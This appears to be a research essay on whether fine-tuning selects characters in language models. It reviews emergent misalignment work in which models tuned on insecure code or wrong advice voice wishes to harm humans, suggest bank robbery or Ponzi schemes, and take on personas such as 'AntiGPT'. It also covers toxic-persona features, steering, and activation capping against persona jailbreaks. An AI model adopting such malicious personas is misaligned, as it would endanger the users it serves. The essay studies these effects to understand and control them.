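After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers became more extreme and less consistent. It chose one of the two ends of the six-point scale 73% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 19% before training. In 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question, its highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart. This happened in two combinations after training on secure code and in none before training.

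General damage doesn't explain the change in GPT-4o. Its accuracy on a knowledge test didn't clearly fall, and it made no errors on a task that used the same response format without a persona. General damage is harder to rule out for the two Qwen models, because training on secure code alone made their ordinary answers much less coherent.

Costa and Vicente also examined one Qwen model's internal states as it read a thousand persona descriptions. They estimated how many directions these states varied in with the participation ratio:

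PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. Four directions with equal variation give a PR of 4. If one has seven times as much as each of the other three, PR falls to 1.9. Moving every persona the same distance in a "dark" direction would leave PR unchanged, so a fall in PR reflects something other than a uniform shift. At the network's final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, a fall about seven percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. This is modest evidence, from one training run of each kind.

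Despite its name, persona-model collapse is nearly the opposite of mode collapse in one respect. A persona's repeated answers became more varied, and the average answers of different personas moved further apart. This shows that tuning can change the characters themselves. Much of that change doesn't require harmful data. The consistency of a persona's answers, measured as the inverse of their spread, fell by 75% on average after tuning on insecure code and by 60% after tuning on secure code.

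### What can selection absorb?

Pure selection can leave a character intact but unreachable through ordinary instructions, so failed steering alone does not refute pure selection. A failure to recognize which answer a character would give is harder for it to explain. A convinced individualist can still say which of two answers a collectivist would give, so selecting the individualist should not remove that ability. Pure selection could still be consistent with the CDEval results if the recognition test mostly measured a habit of choosing one answer, but that habit would need its own explanation. Narrow-data imitation provides one, since the training examples rewarded the same kind of choice every time.

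Pure selection also cannot explain changes in a character that the prompt does bring back. If training only selected among characters, the tour guide in Costa and Vicente's experiment would have the same moral opinions before and after training on code, but its opinions changed. They considered whether a malicious character might be giving the answers instead. When they asked the original models to play toxic personas, the models rated care and fairness lower, while most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. The personas they tried were therefore a poor match, although another might fit better.

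The fuller theory of Marks and colleagues is more flexible because it allows tuning to refine the Assistant. A tuned model asked to play a tour guide may produce the Assistant's imitation of a tour guide, rather than the one the base model would have simulated. If the Assistant takes the description literally, it might well exaggerate the listed traits and neglect the rest, as the models in *The Chameleon's Limit* did.

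If so, a role-play request in a chat tests the Assistant's acting and cannot show whether the original characters survive. A plain-text interview with a tour guide, without a chat template, would be a better test. If the guide's answers were still cruder than the base model's, tuning must have changed more than which character speaks, and pure selection would be wrong. If the answers had the same range as the base model's, selection would remain possible, but so would sharpening that affects only chats.

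## Does tuning change unrelated answers in the way one character would?

The selection account's most distinctive prediction is that tuning on one subject will change answers on other subjects in the way a change of character would. Several experiments since 2025 have found such changes. They measured the content of the answers rather than their variety, so connecting the results to mode collapse requires further argument.

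### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers that left security holes in the code without mentioning them. According to Marks and colleagues, the tuned model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

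Costa and Vicente repeated the training on four models for their study of personas. Each model answered eight open-ended questions thirty times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 (malicious) to 100 (well aligned with human values).

| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
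| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Training the two GPT models on secure code did no harm, so the fall came from the insecurity of the code rather than from training on code in general. The Qwen results are less clear, because even secure code made those models less coherent.

Another control changes only the request. Marks and colleagues report that if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. If the model were merely learning to copy the answers, it should change in the same way in both cases. On the selection account, a helpful person would write insecure code when asked, so the answer is no longer evidence of malice. But the request probably makes insecure code likely even before training, and training on an answer that is already likely changes a model little, which could also explain the result. A stricter control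 would match the two sets of examples on how likely the answers were before training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 questions that might bring out misbehaviour. Copies tuned on every set of wrong answers gave malicious or unethical responses, and those tuned on correct answers did not. A copy tuned on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

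They also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by reinforcement learning with a reward for wrong answers. Misalignment spread to other subjects, and imitating narrow data can't be the cause because this training had no example answers to imitate. The original o3-mini often mentioned in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT, whereas the retrained models sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

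Power sharpening does not explain these results, because it would make an answer that was rare before tuning even rarer. The reward-tilting formula does not predict how answers change on questions that earned no reward.

The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a copy of the model misaligned by insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on secure code, which almost eliminated the misalignment. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. But after this retraining, the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy trained on secure code. Health advice therefore removed most of the general misalignment but less of the habit of writing insecure code, as one would expect if the original training had changed both the speaker and how the speaker writes code.

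### Archaic bird names

Malice is an imperfect test, because developers train assistants to avoid it and almost any disturbance might weaken that training. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after five to ten training steps on harmless human-written text.

A change with no moral content avoids this problem. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper discussed by Marks and colleagues, describes a model trained to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Neither weakened safety training nor a general tendency to give bad answers can explain this. Someone who uses the old bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century, and so would give the number of states at that time.

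It is less clear that the model inferred a person. An old encyclopedia would use the same bird names and give the same number of states, so the training may have selected a period or a type of document. That reading is closer to Jozdien's suggestion that tuning narrows the range of worlds a model simulates. The result supports simulator theory in janus's broad sense more than the claim that tuning selects one character.

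Marks and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although this training had not included or rewarded any German answers. Sharpening does not obviously explain this result. But the model only had to connect a name with one fact, so this is weaker evidence for a whole character than the bird names are.

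### What changes inside the network

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding some amount of a direction to its activations while it writes, and then see how the text changes.

Wang and colleagues looked for directions involved in emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features at a time from a set of 2.1 million. They took the thousand features whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

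The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features are active on sarcasm. One for sarcasm in fiction was more active after training on obviously wrong advice than on subtly wrong advice, and the obviously wrong advice also led to more satirical or absurd answers. This matches how one would interpret a person giving such advice, since someone who says never to see a doctor may well be joking. But no copy's overall pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature, so training did not select one recognisable villain.

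*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give up to 62% misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

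Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors starts with a trait instead of a change in behaviour, and Lambert explains that a short description of the trait is enough. Researchers average the model's activations over answers that show the trait and over answers that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Marks and colleagues report that vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up all cause the corresponding behaviour. Tuning, instructions and examples in the prompt all shift a model along the same vectors. In this respect, tuning affects the network in much the same way as asking it to play a part, as we would expect if the selection account is right.

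Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters by having three tuned models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaging the activations over 1,200 answers for each role. The main dimension on which the roles differed was almost the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the consultants' end of this dimension, but far from either end of the next nine. They define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

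Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on another character. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba. With some steering, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues then used the axis from tuned models to steer two base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to completions with more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. This is good evidence that post-training draws on kinds of people the base model can already represent. In another check, a base model and its tuned version gave nearly identical maps of the roles. That result is less convincing because both models were given the same answers, written by the tuned model.

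Marks and colleagues caution that this research may overcount features that survive from pre-training, because those may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. Wang and colleagues add to this problem by training their autoencoder on pre-training text. Marks and colleagues cite one comparison in which under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model, but such counts depend on the same tools. The steering results are less vulnerable to this objection because they show that the known features affect behaviour, even if the tools miss others.

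### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

One commenter on the persona selection model argued that its defenders could have claimed success whatever the result. Many programmers write insecure code because they are careless or in a hurry, and very few are malicious. If the tuned model had stayed friendly and only written worse code, defenders could have said it was playing an ordinary careless programmer.

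One of the model's authors replied that the trained model should be compared with the same model before training. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious programmer than from a competent and honest one, so training on it should make the model more malicious than it was before, even if it increases carelessness more.

An example with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose 1% of the possible speakers are malicious and leave security holes in 60% of their programs, 9% are careless and leave them in 30%, and 90% are competent and leave them in 1%. One insecure program raises the probability that the speaker is malicious to 14% and the probability that the speaker is careless to 64%. After ten such programs, the speaker is almost certainly malicious. Now suppose instead that careless speakers leave holes in 60% of their programs and malicious ones in 30%. One insecure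 program still raises the probability of malice, to 4.5%, but ten reduce it to about 0.01%.

The reply is therefore right about a single example, but with thousands of examples the prediction depends on which kind of programmer would be more likely to write them. Neither side measured this. A researcher could prompt a base model to write as each kind of programmer and record the probability it gives the training answers. If the answers were more probable from the careless programmer, emergent misalignment would count against the selection account.

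The commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away. To predict no change, one would have to suppose that many modern people use obsolete bird names for fun. The author added that emergent misalignment had convinced several people who had doubted the persona view, so they hadn't gone looking for results to fit a theory they already held. That reduces the worry about hindsight, but less than a prediction written down beforehand would have.

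### Explaining the spread without a character

A change could also spread through internal features that several subjects or traits share. In *PERSONA* (2026), for example, steering a model to be more nervous raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4, because the model's internal directions for the two traits overlap. Several traits could therefore shift together without the model selecting a character.

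The directions may overlap because nervous people in the training text are often careless. In that case, the overlap reflects what people are like, and this explanation differs from selection mostly in vocabulary. The two differ more clearly when a direction's effect depends on who is speaking. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction that tracks which tasks the Assistant prefers. Steering along it changed the choices of all six personas tested, so the characters share at least some of their machinery. On open-ended prompts, however, the same steering seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian more contrarian. We would not expect that if traits were separate dials, each with a fixed effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also concludes that sliders are a poor metaphor for traits, since some pairs of traits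 interfere when combined.

Costa and Vicente cite two other explanations. Soligo and colleagues suggest that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. A general rule of giving harmful answers may be simpler than one that applies only to medicine. Li and colleagues (2026) found that a question's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before tuning, predicts whether the tuned model will answer it harmfully. Prompting a model to be evil gives a different relation between distance and harm. If tuning had simply switched the model to an evil character, the relation should have been the same in both cases.

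The simplest version of selection has difficulty explaining this last finding. A defender could reply that tuning produces a mixture of characters, or that the prompted model is the Assistant playing a villain. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory's predictions about particular questions less definite.

### Behaviour unlike a person's

Marks and colleagues list behaviour that seems to fit no character. Models that are good at mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Some comply with a harmful request if the user adds specially constructed gibberish. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to a writer of limited ability. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know any better. This explanation is reasonable for spelling and arithmetic, but a defender of the theory can use it to dismiss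 almost any failure as poor execution.

Another example from Marks and colleagues is more relevant to mode collapse. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that the statement was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They guess that the model has learned two incompatible traits of the Assistant, saying no to such questions and being knowledgeable. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to prefer one answer to one form of question. It gave that answer even though the character had just worked out that the statement was correct, so repeatedly answering "No" does not seem to follow from the character's beliefs.

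### What this says about lost variety

A partial change of character can increase variety. Suppose a model never gives a malicious answer to some question before tuning, but gives one 20% of the time afterwards. The entropy of whether the answer is malicious rises from zero to 0.72 bits. Variety would fall only if training continued until the new character answered nearly every time. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that tuning can shift a model towards certain characters, but it is not an example of the collapse that the selection account is supposed to explain.

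In the result closest to mode collapse, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that chose between two tasks by coin flip. Heads meant a question about dice probabilities, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message from just before the outcome of the flip, and wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the side that led to its preferred task. The base model usually gave each side a probability of about half.

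Counting only heads and tails, moving from an even split to 88 against 1 cuts the entropy from 1 bit to 0.09. Power sharpening can't cause this, because neither outcome starts out more likely than the other. Pure selection doesn't predict it either, because the user is speaking and the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect how a coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. Reward tilting could also be responsible if safety training made any text leading towards a harmful task less likely. The example connects lost variety with a character's preferences, but a preference for harmless work would not explain why a model tells the same coffee joke every time.

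*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes mode collapse as a pull towards a generic, educated assistant, which makes it hard for a model to play a six-year-old or a struggling student. If that is right, moving a model away from the Assistant should make its answers more varied. No published experiment appears to have measured variety while steering a model along the Assistant Axis or a persona vector.

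In related experiments, steering sometimes reduced diversity and sometimes increased it, so an increase after steering away from the Assistant would mean little without controls. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), stronger steering towards a concept such as toxicity usually reduced diversity, and reduced it more across a whole set of texts than within each text. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) steered models towards divergent thinking. On a word-production task, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average. Steering the activations reduced this to 18.9%, and changing the weights reduced it to about 15%. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports that steering for quality or for a particular language generally increased diversity when the prompt contained no examples, but less consistently when it did.

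### An experiment that would connect the two

The missing experiment would test a base model and its tuned version on two kinds of prompt. Some would ask for stories or advice, where different characters should answer differently. Others would ask for the result of a fair die that someone has already rolled, where the character should make no difference. The experimenter would draw a few hundred answers to each prompt at several steering strengths. Steering just as strongly in random directions would serve as a control, because any disturbance can make answers more varied by making them worse.

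Tuning might concentrate probabilities only when the model is in its usual internal state as the Assistant, or it might do so wherever the model is on the axis. These two versions of sharpening make different predictions. The table gives the change each account predicts, beyond the effect of a random push.

| Test | Selection alone | Sharpening tied to the Assistant's state | Sharpening unrelated to the axis |
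|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, steered slightly away: stories | More varied | More varied | No change |
| Tuned model, steered slightly away: dice | No change | More even | No change |
| Base model, steered towards the Assistant: stories | Less varied | No change | No change |

The first two accounts predict the same thing about a tuned model's stories but different things about its answers to the dice prompts. If moving the model away from the Assistant also made its reported rolls more evenly distributed, a change of character would not explain it, unless the new character reported the roll honestly and the Assistant had been making it up.

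The base model is the more important test, because no one has optimised it for anything except prediction. If steering it towards the Assistant narrowed its stories about as much as post-training does, selecting a character would be enough to cause collapse. If it wrote as a helpful professional and still produced a wide range of stories, post-training would have to narrow them in some other way. Steering the base model equally hard towards another character, such as a pirate, would test whether strong steering towards any character has the same effect.

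Adding a fixed amount of a direction risks pushing the model too far, into the mystical voice that Lu and colleagues found. Their method of activation capping would give finer control:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is a chosen limit. If τ is 5, the rule moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 where it is. Lu and colleagues used this rule to keep models close to the Assistant, which cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on capability tests. Replacing "min" with "max" turns the lower limit into an upper one. An experimenter could then hold a tuned model at the position its base model usually occupies when writing stories, and see how much of the lost variety comes back.
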